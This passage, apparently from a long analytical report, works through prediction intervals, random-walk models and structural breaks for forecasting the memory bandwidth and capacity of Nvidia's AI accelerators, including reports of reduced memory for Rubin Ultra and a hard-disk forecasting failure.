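The faster forecast is 57% higher. A model with 140 GB of weights, serving one user from a single package, could generate at most about 320 tokens a second under the slower forecast and 500 under the faster one.

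The confidence intervals are too narrow to account for this difference. Compounding the ends of Epoch AI's interval gives 38 to 55 TB per second, and doing the same for the flagships gives 65 to 76, so the ranges don't overlap. Growth at the H100-to-Rubin rate of 55% a year gives 170 TB per second, far above both ranges. To show the uncertainty in a growth rate, a forecaster should therefore refit the trend with other defensible samples and starting years, and report how much the result changes.

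## How wide a forecast from three to five points should be

Even when forecasters agree on the sample and the starting year, the next chip will not fall exactly on their trend line. A forecast of the bandwidth of Nvidia's 2030 accelerator therefore needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the chip's actual value with a stated probability. With data from three or four chips, this interval is wide, and its width can be estimated only roughly.

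### The growth rate and the next chip

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, reserves "confidence interval" for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a growth rate, and "prediction interval" for a future value. More data can narrow a confidence interval almost to nothing, but a prediction interval stays at least as wide as the scatter of individual chips around the trend line.

For the 18 yearly flagships in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study, the confidence interval for growth in memory capacity extends only a few percentage points either side of 30% a year. But if about one flagship came out each year, the published growth rate and R² imply enough scatter that a 95% prediction interval for the next flagship's capacity runs from half the trend value to twice it.

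Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the standard formula for a fitted line:

ŷ ± *t* × √[MSE × (1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)²)]

Here ŷ is the height of the line at the forecast date *x*, *n* is the number of chips and x̄ is their average date. MSE, the mean squared error, measures scatter. It is the sum of the chips' squared distances from the line, divided by *n* − 2. Inside the round brackets, the 1 accounts for the new chip's own scatter, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance between *x* and x̄. Dropping the 1 turns the formula into a confidence interval for the line.

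The multiplier *t* accounts for having to estimate the scatter from the same few chips. For a 95% interval, Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* lists 12.7 for three points, 4.3 for four and 3.2 for five. With a very large sample it would be 1.96. The value for three points is so high because a line can pass exactly through any two points, so only the third gives any information about scatter.

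### Three chips and a forecast for 2026

The forecasts from here on are original calculations from published specifications and launch years. The A100 launched in 2020 with a memory bandwidth of 1.555 TB per second, and the H100 followed in 2022 with 3.35 TB per second. The 2024 B200 has a bandwidth of 8 TB per second, according to CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*.

The natural logarithms of these bandwidths are 0.441, 1.209 and 2.079. The best-fitting line rises by 0.409 a year, which is growth of 51%, and reaches 2.881 in 2026, or 17.8 TB per second. The chips lie very close to it, with an MSE of 0.00177. Since 2026 is four years from the average date of 2022, the round brackets come to

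1 + 1/3 + 4²/(2² + 0² + 2²) = 3.33,

and the half-width of the interval is

12.7 × √(0.00177 × 3.33) = 0.975.

Adding or subtracting 0.975 on a logarithmic scale means multiplying or dividing by e^0.975, or 2.65, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 6.7 to 47 TB per second. Chatfield notes that an interval converted back from logarithms keeps its stated probability.

A forecaster could easily report a much narrower range by using only the uncertainty in the growth rate. The 95% confidence interval for growth is 25% to 82% a year, and compounding those rates for two years from the B200 gives 12 to 26 TB per second. That range leaves out how far the new chip may fall from the trend line and the uncertainty in the line's level in 2024.

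Rubin's current figure of 19.2 TB per second is only 8% above the central forecast, but the forecast range of 7 to 47 TB per second was wide enough to include almost anything Nvidia might have built. The forecast would also have passed if Rubin had shipped with the 13 TB per second that Nvidia first announced or the 22 it gave at launch.

### Adding Rubin

With Rubin as a fourth point, the same method can forecast 2030, but the result depends heavily on which of Nvidia's three figures the forecaster uses.

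| Rubin's bandwidth (TB/s) | Growth per year | Forecast for 2030 (TB/s) | 95% prediction interval (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (March 2025) | 44% | 61 | 21–173 |
| 22 (January 2026) | 55% | 121 | 59–247 |
| 19.2 (current) | 52% | 101 | 72–142 |

The highest of the three bandwidth figures for Rubin is 1.7 times the lowest, but the highest 2030 forecast is twice the lowest. Raising Rubin's bandwidth by 1% raises the 2030 forecast by 1.3%, so Nvidia's cut from 22 to 19.2 TB/s lowers it by 16%.

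With 19.2, the interval for 2030 spans a factor of two, compared with seven for the three-chip interval for 2026, even though the new forecast extends twice as far ahead. The interval is narrower because the multiplier falls from 12.7 to 4.3 and because 19.2 happens to lie close to the line through the earlier chips, which keeps the estimated scatter small. With 13, the scatter is three times as large. A forecaster who used the current figure would give a 95% range that excludes the central forecast based on Nvidia's first announcement.

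### When errors carry forward

The regression formula treats each chip's distance from the line as independent of the others, so if one generation falls short, the next is expected to be back on the line. But a shortfall could persist, because engineers start each generation from the memory, packaging and suppliers of the one before.

In a random walk with drift, each step adds an average amount of growth, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shock persists because the next step starts from wherever the last one ended. SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* compares this model with a fixed trend line in the ideal case where the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly. The prediction interval around the fixed line is equally wide at every horizon, while the random walk's interval widens with the square root of the number of steps because the shocks accumulate.

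Real forecasters must also estimate the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the error for that case. Suppose a series has *m* observed steps, each with a shock of variance *K*², and the forecast goes τ steps ahead. The future shocks contribute a variance of τ*K*². The average of *m* steps misses the true drift by an amount with variance *K*²/*m*, and because the forecast repeats that mistake τ times, it contributes τ²*K*²/*m*. The total is

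*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The first part of the uncertainty is larger at short horizons, and the two parts are equal when the forecast extends as many steps ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, the second part, uncertainty about the growth rate, is larger.

The number of changes between chips, *m*, is one less than the number of chips, so four chips give *m* = 3. The drift is the last value minus the first, divided by *m*. The values in between don't affect the drift and only help estimate the size of the shocks.

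Nvidia's flagships from the A100 to Rubin came out two years apart, so each generation can count as one step. Bandwidth rose 2.15-fold, 2.39-fold and 2.40-fold, an average of 2.31-fold per generation. Two more generations take Rubin's 19.2 TB per second to 103 in 2030. The three steps have a standard deviation of 0.061 in logarithms, and τ + τ²/*m* is 2 + 4/3, or 3.33. The multiplier is again 4.3, so the half-width is

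4.3 × 0.061 × √3.33 = 0.48,

which means dividing or multiplying by 1.61. The interval runs from 64 to 166 TB per second.

| Rubin's bandwidth (TB/s) | Random-walk forecast for 2030 (TB/s) | 95% interval (TB/s) | Top ÷ bottom, random walk | Top ÷ bottom, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 54 | 11–256 | 23 | 8 |
| 22 | 129 | 49–337 | 7 | 4 |
| 19.2 | 103 | 64–166 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The two models give similar central forecasts, but the random walk gives a wider range in every case. The difference is greatest with Rubin at 13 TB per second, which would have broken the earlier pattern. Regression then gives a 2026 trend value of 14.3 TB per second and assumes that later chips will return to the trend. The random walk forecast starts from 13, and the smaller-than-expected step raises its estimate of how large shocks can be.

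Statistical tests exist for deciding which model a series follows, but Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series, which usually had 15 or 20 points, much too short for such tests. Four points are certainly too few. The random walk is the safer choice because it allows for lasting shortfalls.

### How the formula performed on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, many industrial chemicals and beer in Japan. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data available by then. Each hindcast used the five most recent yearly changes (*m* = 5). They made 8,212 in total, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

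Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the volatility estimated for that technology at that date, so that they could compare technologies as different as beer and DNA sequencing. Errors grew with the horizon τ much as τ + τ²/*m* predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the basic formula implied. They attribute this to shocks that tend to come in runs, so an unusually good year often follows another. When they added this correlation to the model, it matched both the size of the errors and their distribution.

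Doubling the variance would widen the bandwidth interval from 64–166 to 52–202 TB per second. This correction is rough because the factor of two comes from yearly data with five steps, while the bandwidth series has three two-year steps.

Farmer and Lafond's test is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to old data would be, because they compared every hindcast with outcomes that it had not used. However, they chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole history. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the tests are weaker evidence about those that stall. The tests also concern cost, whereas bandwidth per package can rise simply because a maker builds a larger and more expensive package.

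The formula also shows why three or four chips are too few. Farmer and Lafond find that the average squared error, measured against the estimated volatility, includes a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor is 1.15 with 16 steps, 2 with five, 3 with four, and infinite with three. A 95% interval still exists for three steps, but occasionally the three steps will be almost equal, so the estimated volatility will be close to zero and the actual error will be enormous by comparison. For this reason, they tested nothing shorter than four steps, or five data points.

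### Why a close fit to four points says little

A high R², which forecasters often cite as evidence that a trend is reliable, does little to narrow a forecast from so few points. The four-chip fits above have an R² of 0.988 with Rubin at 13 TB per second, 0.996 at 22 and 0.999 at 19.2, but their forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of two.

R² is high because bandwidth grew 12-fold over the period, so even a substantial departure from the line is a small share of the total variation. Farmer and Lafond estimate that yearly changes in the logarithm of transistor costs had a standard deviation of 0.24, more than five times the size of the shocks estimated from the four chips. Four points from a random walk with shocks that large, growing as fast as Nvidia's bandwidth, would still typically have an R² of about 0.98.

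Memory bandwidth may really grow more steadily than transistor costs fell. If its shocks were as large as those to transistor costs, three generations as similar as these would occur only about 3% of the time. But the similarity depends partly on which version of the A100 is used. Nvidia also launched an 80 GB version in 2020, with a bandwidth of 2.039 TB per second, and using it raises the 3% to about a third.

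The same substitution in the three-chip forecast lowers the growth rate from 51% to 41% a year and the central forecast for 2026 from 17.8 to 14.9 TB per second, while R² is still 0.976. But the 95% prediction interval widens from 6.7–47 to 0.4–514 TB per second. Either version of the A100 is a defensible choice, so the first interval was fairly narrow only because the three values happened to fall close to the fitted trend. Fitting a trend to three points leaves only one observation to measure scatter, so the width of the interval is itself close to a guess.

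### Why even these intervals are too narrow

All the intervals so far assume that the model is right. According to Penn State's page, the formula applies only to values "within the scope of the model", and a forecast for 2030 from chips released by 2026 lies outside the range of the data. The formula also requires errors that are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and four chips are too few to check either condition.

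R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty in this kind of forecast: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the data will continue. Most software counts only the first. In a test of exponential smoothing, a common family of forecasting methods, intervals that should have contained 95% of later observations contained 71% to 87%. The formulas used here also include parameter uncertainty, which matters a great deal in small samples, but not the last two sources.

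Chatfield describes an extreme case from a 1995 study by Draper, in which ten economic models used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. The models' intervals often differed greatly, and none contained the actual price. In Draper's analysis, only about 20% of the total uncertainty remained once a model was chosen, and a standard interval includes only that part. Oil prices are more erratic than chip specifications, so that percentage should not be applied to bandwidth. But an interval from a single model of a chip trend also leaves out the uncertainty about which model to use.

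One response is to quote a lower probability. Chatfield reports Granger's suggestion to use 50% intervals, which are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions, but finds it undesirable to give a range that will be wrong half the time. An 80% interval is a compromise. For the first three-chip series, it runs from 14 to 23 TB per second, compared with 7 to 47 at 95%, and would have missed if Rubin had shipped at 13. The narrower range may be more useful for planning, as long as the forecaster states the probability.

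### Can a forecaster borrow more points?

Forecasters can use more than four chips. Epoch AI's database covers accelerators from several makers, and Nvidia was selling datacenter GPUs long before the A100. More points would lower the multiplier and give a better estimate of scatter, provided they contain new information.

Upgrades within a generation add very little evidence about the trend. Blackwell Ultra is a separate product from the B200, but both have a bandwidth of about 8 TB per second, based on Wccftech's description of Rubin's original 13 TB per second as a 60% increase over Blackwell Ultra. Including both chips would raise the number of points to five and cut the multiplier from 4.3 to 3.2 without adding evidence from another generation.

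Other makers' chips are better candidates. If AMD's bandwidth had followed its own random walk with independent shocks of similar size, adding three AMD steps to Nvidia's three would reduce the multiplier to 2.8. But the two companies respond to each other's plans, and their bandwidths for 2026 ended up only 2% apart. They also use the same kind of memory, so a problem with HBM4 could hold back both.

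This correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging. If the shocks to two series have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the series reduces the variance of the estimated growth rate by only 10%. That makes the interval for the 2030 forecast about 2% narrower on a logarithmic scale, if the multiplier stays the same. The 0.8 is an assumption, and four chips from each maker would be too few to estimate the correlation.

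Adding older Nvidia chips lowers the forecast and makes the prediction interval much wider. The A100, H100, B200 and Rubin alone give growth of 52% a year and a 2030 forecast of 101 TB per second, with an interval of 72 to 142. The natural fifth point is the P100 of 2016, Nvidia's first chip with HBM, at 0.732 TB per second. Adding it lowers growth to 39% a year and the forecast to 57 TB per second. The interval widens to 14 to 238, even though the multiplier drops from 4.3 to 3.2. Including the V100 of 2017 as well, at 0.9 TB per second, gives a forecast of 55 and an interval of 19 to 160.

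The interval widens because bandwidth only doubled in the four years from the P100 to the A100, then more than doubled every two years. One straight line cannot fit both periods closely. Either growth has changed permanently and the older chips are misleading, or growth varies a lot between generations and the four recent chips made it look steadier than it is. Going back to 2007 doesn't settle which is true. Del Sozzo and colleagues' flagship growth rate of 29.6% a year would take Rubin's bandwidth to 54 TB per second in 2030, well below the bottom of the interval from the four recent chips.

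Farmer and Lafond's results give some support to using the longer record. Their forecast errors kept falling as they increased the number of past steps from 4 to 16, roughly as expected if growth rates are stable. Across their technologies, the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from including older, possibly outdated years. This result is an average over 53 cost series, so it does not rule out a lasting change in one product line.

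Farmer and Lafond estimate each technology's growth rate and volatility from its own data alone, and use the other technologies to check how large forecast errors usually are. For a series as short as Nvidia's, a forecaster could borrow more carefully by taking only the volatility from other technologies and estimating the growth rate from the four chips.

With the transistor volatility of 0.24 a year, the random-walk interval for 2030 runs from 30 to 346 TB per second. This uses six years of data, a four-year horizon and the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, since the transistor series has 38 yearly values. DRAM, the type of memory HBM is made from, has a volatility of 0.38, which gives an interval of 15 to 702 TB per second. That range is probably too wide because DRAM prices, unlike a chip's bandwidth, swing with supply and demand.

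Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile. Under their fitted relationship, a technology improving as fast as Nvidia's bandwidth would have a yearly volatility of about 0.34, roughly eight times the 0.043 implied by the four chips. Even if bandwidth is steadier than most fast-improving technologies, a range as narrow as 72 to 142 TB per second is hard to defend. In the transistor-based range and the ranges that include older chips, the upper end is about 9 to 17 times the lower end, and a 95% forecast for 2030 should be about that wide.

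## When the process behind the series changes

Prediction intervals calculated from Nvidia's last four chips assume that the same process will produce the next ones. A structural break is a change in that process, after which the old growth rate no longer applies. Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, may bring one. Nvidia showed it with 1 TB of memory per package in March 2026, but by August there were reports of test versions with less memory than today's Rubin.

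### Telling a break from scatter

Chips miss the trend line for many small reasons, even when the process behind them stays the same. These misses are temporary in the regression model, while in a random walk they permanently shift the level but leave the average growth per generation unchanged. A break either changes the average growth or shifts the level by far more than we would expect from past shocks.

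Four chips are too few to detect a break statistically. The usual test is to fit one line to the chips before the suspected break and another to those after it, then check whether the two lines fit much better than a single line through all the chips. With two chips on each side, both lines would fit perfectly, leaving no scatter to judge the improvement against.

Checking whether a new chip falls outside the prediction interval doesn't help with memory capacity, because the interval is too wide. The A100 and H100 had 80 GB, the B200 192 GB and Rubin 288 GB. The best-fitting line rises by 27% a year and reaches 352 GB in 2027, with a 95% prediction interval from 73 GB to 1.7 TB. Rubin Ultra would fall within that interval with either 192 GB or 1 TB. To tell whether the process has changed, a forecaster has to look at how Nvidia arrives at a specification.

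### Specifications are choices

The regression formula treats each chip's distance from the trend line as a random draw, but Nvidia chooses its specifications by weighing cost, supply, rivals and packaging limits.

The clearest example of a choice driven by supply involves a different kind of memory. *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), a June note from the market research firm TrendForce, reported that Nvidia had halved the memory attached to its Vera processors. Memory makers had offered Nvidia only about 60% of what it needed for 2027, so the company put less memory in each module to ship more modules. TrendForce called this a "supply-driven architectural compromise" and stressed that Nvidia's total demand for memory had not fallen.

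HBM involves the same trade-off. If Nvidia used stacks of eight memory dies ("8-high") instead of 12, each package would have a third less memory, but the same supply of dies would fill 50% more packages. A company that can sell every accelerator it makes may well prefer the extra packages.

Competition can push the other way, as when Nvidia sought faster memory for Rubin to outdo AMD. Packaging also sets limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues* relayed rumours of low yields and of large packages warping, but these rumours are weak evidence.

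These pressures can last for years and affect several products at once. A memory shortage, for example, pushes down every affected specification until the shortage ends. The forecast errors would then be correlated, which violates the regression formula's assumption that errors are independent.

### Rubin Ultra's memory

Nvidia previewed Rubin Ultra in March 2025 with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory in 16 stacks of HBM4E, the planned successor to HBM4. A year later it showed the hardware. Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* again listed four dies and 1 TB, with a launch in 2027.

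TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027*, published on 4 August 2026, was the first detailed report of a possible cut. TrendForce said that until mid-2026 Nvidia had planned to use 12-high HBM4E, and that it then began evaluating three lesser options: 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. The final specification was still undecided, according to TrendForce.

A few days later, The Information, citing three people with direct knowledge of the trial, reported that Nvidia had been testing at least three versions, some with less memory than it had announced. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* gave the capacities from that report as 192 GB and 256 GB, and noted that SemiAnalysis had already mentioned a possible downgrade. The three accounts agree, but they may share sources in the supply chain.

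The 192 GB figure makes sense in terms of stacks. Micron's HBM4 stack for Rubin holds 36 GB in 12 layers, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026), so each layer holds 3 GB. Rubin has eight stacks:

8 stacks × 12 layers × 3 GB = 288 GB.

With 8-high stacks, the same package would hold

8 stacks × 8 layers × 3 GB = 192 GB.

Eight stacks would also fit a smaller package. In July 2026, James reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra for a two-die version because of manufacturing concerns. The 192 GB version may be this two-die package, though that is an inference from the arithmetic. If so, part of the cut comes from selling a smaller unit under the same name, but memory per die would also fall, from 250 GB in the 1 TB design to 96 GB. Rubin has 144 GB per die.

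The original plan is also not entirely clear. To reach 1 TB with 16 stacks of 12 layers, each layer would need to hold more than 5 GB, compared with 3 GB in Micron's HBM4. If TrendForce is right about the 12 layers, Nvidia's working target may have been below 1 TB well before the summer.

The latest detailed report, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), was published on 8 September and described a move towards 8-high stacks. That would be more than a test, but it is unconfirmed. Nvidia's own statements have been much more general. In its quarterly results of 17 November, Nvidia quoted Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, as saying "our roadmap is on track". *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that the roadmap still had Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its successor, Feynman,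 in 2028. Neither statement contradicts the reports, because a chip can launch on time with less memory.

As of early December 2026, the position is as follows. The 1 TB appears to be the last capacity Nvidia gave in public.

| | Nvidia's statements | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per package | 1 TB (March 2026) | 192 and 256 GB versions in testing (August); move towards 8-high stacks (September) |
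| Compute dies per package | Four (March 2026) | Two (July) |
| Rubin Ultra launch | 2027 (November) | Second half of 2027 (August) |
| Kyber rack | 2027 (March); "Our roadmap is intact" (July) | 2028 (July) |

Extending the trend from the A100 to Rubin gave a forecast of 840 GB for 2031. That looks too low compared with a 1 TB chip in 2027, but would look too high compared with a 192 GB one.

### The Kyber rack

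On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis posted that Kyber, the planned 144-package rack for Rubin Ultra, had been delayed by more than 12 months, from 2027 to 2028. It blamed the midplane, a large circuit board that sits between the computing trays and the switch trays and carries every NVLink connection in the rack.

James describes the board as three 26-layer sections pressed into one 78-layer stack with an area of nearly a square metre. Its copper traces are at most 25 micrometres apart, and signals weaken as the layer count grows. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap, two Oberon racks bolted back to back, after large customers objected to running them as one unit.

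Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no further details. As James points out, the statement could refer to the original roadmap or to one Nvidia had already changed. Li reported the reply as a denial. Ten days after SemiAnalysis's post, Tom's Hardware noted that Jensen Huang had promised large volumes of Vera Rubin systems but had not addressed the delay.

Most coverage of the reported Kyber delay traces back to SemiAnalysis's post, so the number of articles adds little evidence. But SemiAnalysis has a good recent record, having predicted in February that Rubin's bandwidth would fall short. A forecast that depends on Kyber arriving in 2027 is therefore doubtful, even though Nvidia has not confirmed a delay.

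A delay to the rack does not necessarily delay the chip. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, cited supply-chain sources in Taiwan who thought the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to compensate by selling many more Oberon racks, including ones with Rubin Ultra, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. Memory per package could then stay on its trend while memory per rack departed from its own.

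The changes in package count and memory per package multiply. A Kyber rack with 144 packages of 1 TB would have 144 TB of HBM. An Oberon rack with 72 packages of 192 GB would have 13.8 TB, about a tenth of the Kyber rack's total and a third less than a Rubin rack has now.

Interconnect would also stall. Shilov reports that Kyber's new NVLink switch was meant to connect more packages at the same 3.6 TB per second that Nvidia then listed for Rubin. Without Kyber, Rubin Ultra's link would be no faster than Nvidia first promised for Rubin, and it would connect no more packages.

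### Why memory is short

Memory makers can use the same factory capacity for HBM or for the ordinary DRAM in servers and phones. TrendForce gives two reasons for the reconsideration of Rubin Ultra. It expects a general DRAM shortage in 2027 to limit the number of wafers (the silicon discs on which dies are made) that suppliers can devote to HBM. It was also unclear when 12-high HBM4E would pass testing and how quickly suppliers could raise its yield.

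Ordinary memory now competes strongly with HBM for those wafers. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, citing TrendForce, reported that standard server memory modules had become more profitable than HBM. Suppliers can therefore switch production if a customer refuses their HBM price. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a commentator's blog post, estimates that HBM also uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

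New factories will take time. Borecraft dates one Samsung plant to 2028 and a Micron plant to 2027 at the earliest. According to 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, which is growth of about 15% a year.

TrendForce expects suppliers to ship 50–60% more HBM in 2027, measured in bits, but not enough to keep up with demand. Suppose Nvidia's HBM supply grows by 55% and it switches entirely from 288 GB packages to one new size. It could then make 55% fewer packages than in 2026 if each held 1 TB, or 2.3 times as many if each held 192 GB. Real product lines overlap, but a 3.5-fold increase in memory per package still requires either a very large increase in supply or a fall in the number of packages.

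Nobody could have found this constraint in the memory capacities of the A100, H100, B200 and Rubin, because each figure gives only the memory in one package. The figures don't include how many packages Nvidia sells, how many bits suppliers can make or what phone and server makers will pay for those bits. As sales grew, each additional gigabyte per package required more memory in total, but the capacity figures would have been the same if Nvidia had sold a tenth as many chips.

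A forecaster who also followed memory prices and suppliers' allocations would have had some warning. TrendForce says that cloud companies and server makers had already reduced the memory in their servers in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia's cut to Vera came two months before the detailed reports on Rubin Ultra.

A shortage may be only a temporary break. If new factories relieve it by 2029, capacity per package could return to its old path after a few low years, and a forecast for 2031 might need little change. Capacity could also resume growing at the old rate from a lower level, as a random walk would predict. Knowing that a shortage may make 2027 low is not enough to tell which of these will follow.

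### Steps that happen once

Growth can also come from a step that won't repeat soon. HBM4 doubled the number of data connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048, which doubles bandwidth at the same speed per connection, according to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. Evertiq reports that Micron's HBM4 has 2.3 times the bandwidth of its HBM3E, and the extra connections account for a factor of two.

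The same step produced most of Rubin's improvement. The B200 and Rubin both have eight stacks, so the 2.4-fold rise in bandwidth breaks down into

2 (connections per stack) × 1.2 (speed per connection) = 2.4.

Without the wider interface, bandwidth would have grown by about 10% a year between those two chips instead of 55%. The previous generational increase, from the H100 to the B200, had different causes. The number of stacks rose from five to eight, a factor of 1.6, and bandwidth per stack rose by a factor of 1.5. The trend looked steady because the two generational increases were almost the same size.

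A fitted growth rate spreads the doubling over the whole period and then repeats it in the forecast. Forecasting the number of stacks, connections per stack and speed per connection separately is more informative, because anyone who expects another 2.4-fold increase by 2028 then has to say which of these will produce it.

For Rubin Ultra, TrendForce expects 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection with HBM4E, or 11 to 12 with improved HBM4. If the chip has eight stacks with 2,048 connections each, its bandwidth would be 29 to 33 TB per second with HBM4E, or 23 to 25 with the improved HBM4. Extending the four-chip trend of 52% a year from Rubin's 19.2 TB per second gives 29 in 2027, so the HBM4E version would stay on trend even if its capacity fell. TrendForce says Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is speed, and any cut in capacity would probably come from using fewer layers. Capacity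 and bandwidth grew at similar rates in the longer records, but they could therefore grow at different rates in the future.

### Chips that do without HBM

Some chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, fast memory built into the processor. Examples are Groq's language processing unit (LPU) and Cerebras's wafer-scale engine, a single chip about the size of a dinner plate. An LPU can read its memory at 150 TB per second, nearly eight times Rubin's rate, but its HBM bandwidth is zero because it has no HBM.

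SRAM's disadvantage is its low capacity, because it takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM. Cerebras's WSE-3, from 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM. Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight would need four of these enormous chips but could fit in one Rubin package. Operators therefore have to split large models across many SRAM chips, which makes the links between chips more important.

These designs could make a forecast wrong without changing Nvidia's HBM series. The series would still describe HBM accelerators correctly, but it would be a less useful guide to how fast AI companies can run their models. Adding an LPU to the series would not help, because its much higher bandwidth and much lower capacity would look like sudden breaks in the trend.

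The possibility is serious enough that Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. HBM accelerators will probably still serve most large models for the next two years or so, because so many are already in use or on order. That is less certain for 2031, so forecasters looking that far ahead should state whether they mean all AI chips or only those with HBM.

### Is a roadmap better than a trend?

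If chip makers choose their specifications, their roadmaps seem a natural basis for forecasts. Nvidia's engineers know how many memory stacks fit in the next package and which memory they have ordered, information that a trend line doesn't include. Roadmaps also give advance notice of one-off steps, such as a new type of memory, that forecasters couldn't predict from a growth rate.

Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap correctly placed Rubin in 2026, and Rubin's flagship version kept its 288 GB of memory even though its advertised bandwidth changed. For forecasts a year or so ahead, a roadmap is a better starting point than extending a short trend.

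The roadmap's error may be much larger for Rubin Ultra. If the chip has 192 GB, the roadmap's 1 TB will have been too high by a factor of 5.2, and the trend's 352 GB too high by a factor of 1.8. If it has 1 TB, the roadmap will have been exactly right and the trend too low by a factor of 2.8. The trend will have been closer if the capacity is below about 590 GB, as it is in both reported test versions.

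One reason for such misses is that a roadmap describes what a company would like to build if it can get the parts. Patel and colleagues used the 1 TB figure from Nvidia's roadmap to forecast HBM demand, and expected Nvidia to account for most of that demand in 2027, with Rubin Ultra as a major cause. Within a year, SemiAnalysis reported a possible downgrade. Nvidia, AMD, Google and others can each publish a plan that is feasible on its own, even when suppliers cannot make enough memory for all of them. Companies also have commercial reasons to announce ambitious targets, since customers and investors compare these targets with rivals' targets.

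Roadmaps also cover only a few years. Nvidia's currently extends to Feynman in 2028, so a forecast for 2031 still has to extrapolate for three years. If that extrapolation starts from an announced figure, any error in the figure carries forward. At 27% growth a year, starting from a 1 TB chip in 2027 gives 2.6 TB in 2031, while starting from a 192 GB chip gives 0.5 TB.

According to Kerravala, Kress said that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. The agreements should make another severe shortage less likely, but Nvidia could use the additional memory to sell more packages rather than to put more memory in each one.

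## The case for extending trends anyway, and its record

Four chips support only a wide forecast for 2030, and Nvidia may change course before then. Forecasters who extend the trend anyway usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Technology trends usually persist.
2. Expert judgement does no better than extending the trend.
3. A forecaster has to use something.
4. A forecaster should therefore extend the trend.

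The case for extending trends has some merit. A forecast that extended the trend through the A100, H100 and B200 would have come within 8% of Rubin's bandwidth, while one that assumed no change from the B200 would have been 58% too low.

A forecaster has to use something, but it doesn't have to be the recent trend. The alternatives are a longer record, a slowed-down version of the trend, the maker's roadmap, and a wide range with no favoured number. Needing a number also doesn't make it accurate. The case for extending trends therefore depends mostly on whether trends persist and whether expert forecasts can be more accurate than extended trends.

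### How often trends persist

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are the best evidence that trends persist, although they cover only technologies that did keep improving. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* adds some support from chip data. Epoch AI took six GPU features, including memory size and bandwidth, and compared how well a straight line on a logarithmic scale and several curves fit GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. None of the curves raised R² by as much as 0.01 over the straight line, and some implied that future GPUs would be worse than current ones.

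That is a good reason to prefer a straight line for describing the past, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a series can look straight until it flattens. Hard-disk capacity and processor clock speed both flattened in this way. Both cases are well known because the forecasts failed, so they illustrate how trends break but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Hard disks

In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Mark Kryder and Chang Soo Kim of Carnegie Mellon University looked at whether any newer kind of memory could displace hard disks by 2020. They projected the storage density and performance of each technology, assuming that the newer ones would solve their remaining problems and that hard disks would keep improving at their then-current rate.

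Accounts of the forecast differ. Neowin's *Magnetic-based HDDs still cheapest in 2020* reported that a 2.5-inch drive, the size used in laptops, would hold more than 14 TB and cost about $40. The Register (2014) reported a capacity of more than 40 TB on two platters, the spinning discs that hold the data.

Both versions of the forecast were far off. In November 2014, The Register reported that most 2.5-inch drives held 500 GB per platter. Capacity would then have had to grow 55% a year to reach 14 TB on two platters by 2020, or 85% a year to reach 40 TB. In 2020 the largest 2.5-inch drives held 5 TB on five platters.

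The fall in disk storage prices began to slow in 2010, before floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in October 2011, so the slowdown did not start with the floods, which forecasters might not have been able to foresee. By 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at the old pace. The Register attributed the slowdown to the growing difficulty and expense of fitting more bits on a platter.

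The forecast failed even though the cost of disk storage had fallen by 30–40% a year for about three decades. The study did better on relative cost. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (Zyga, 2009) reported that the researchers expected hard disks to remain cheaper per terabyte than their competitors in 2020, and disks were still cheaper than flash memory that year.

### Processor clock speed

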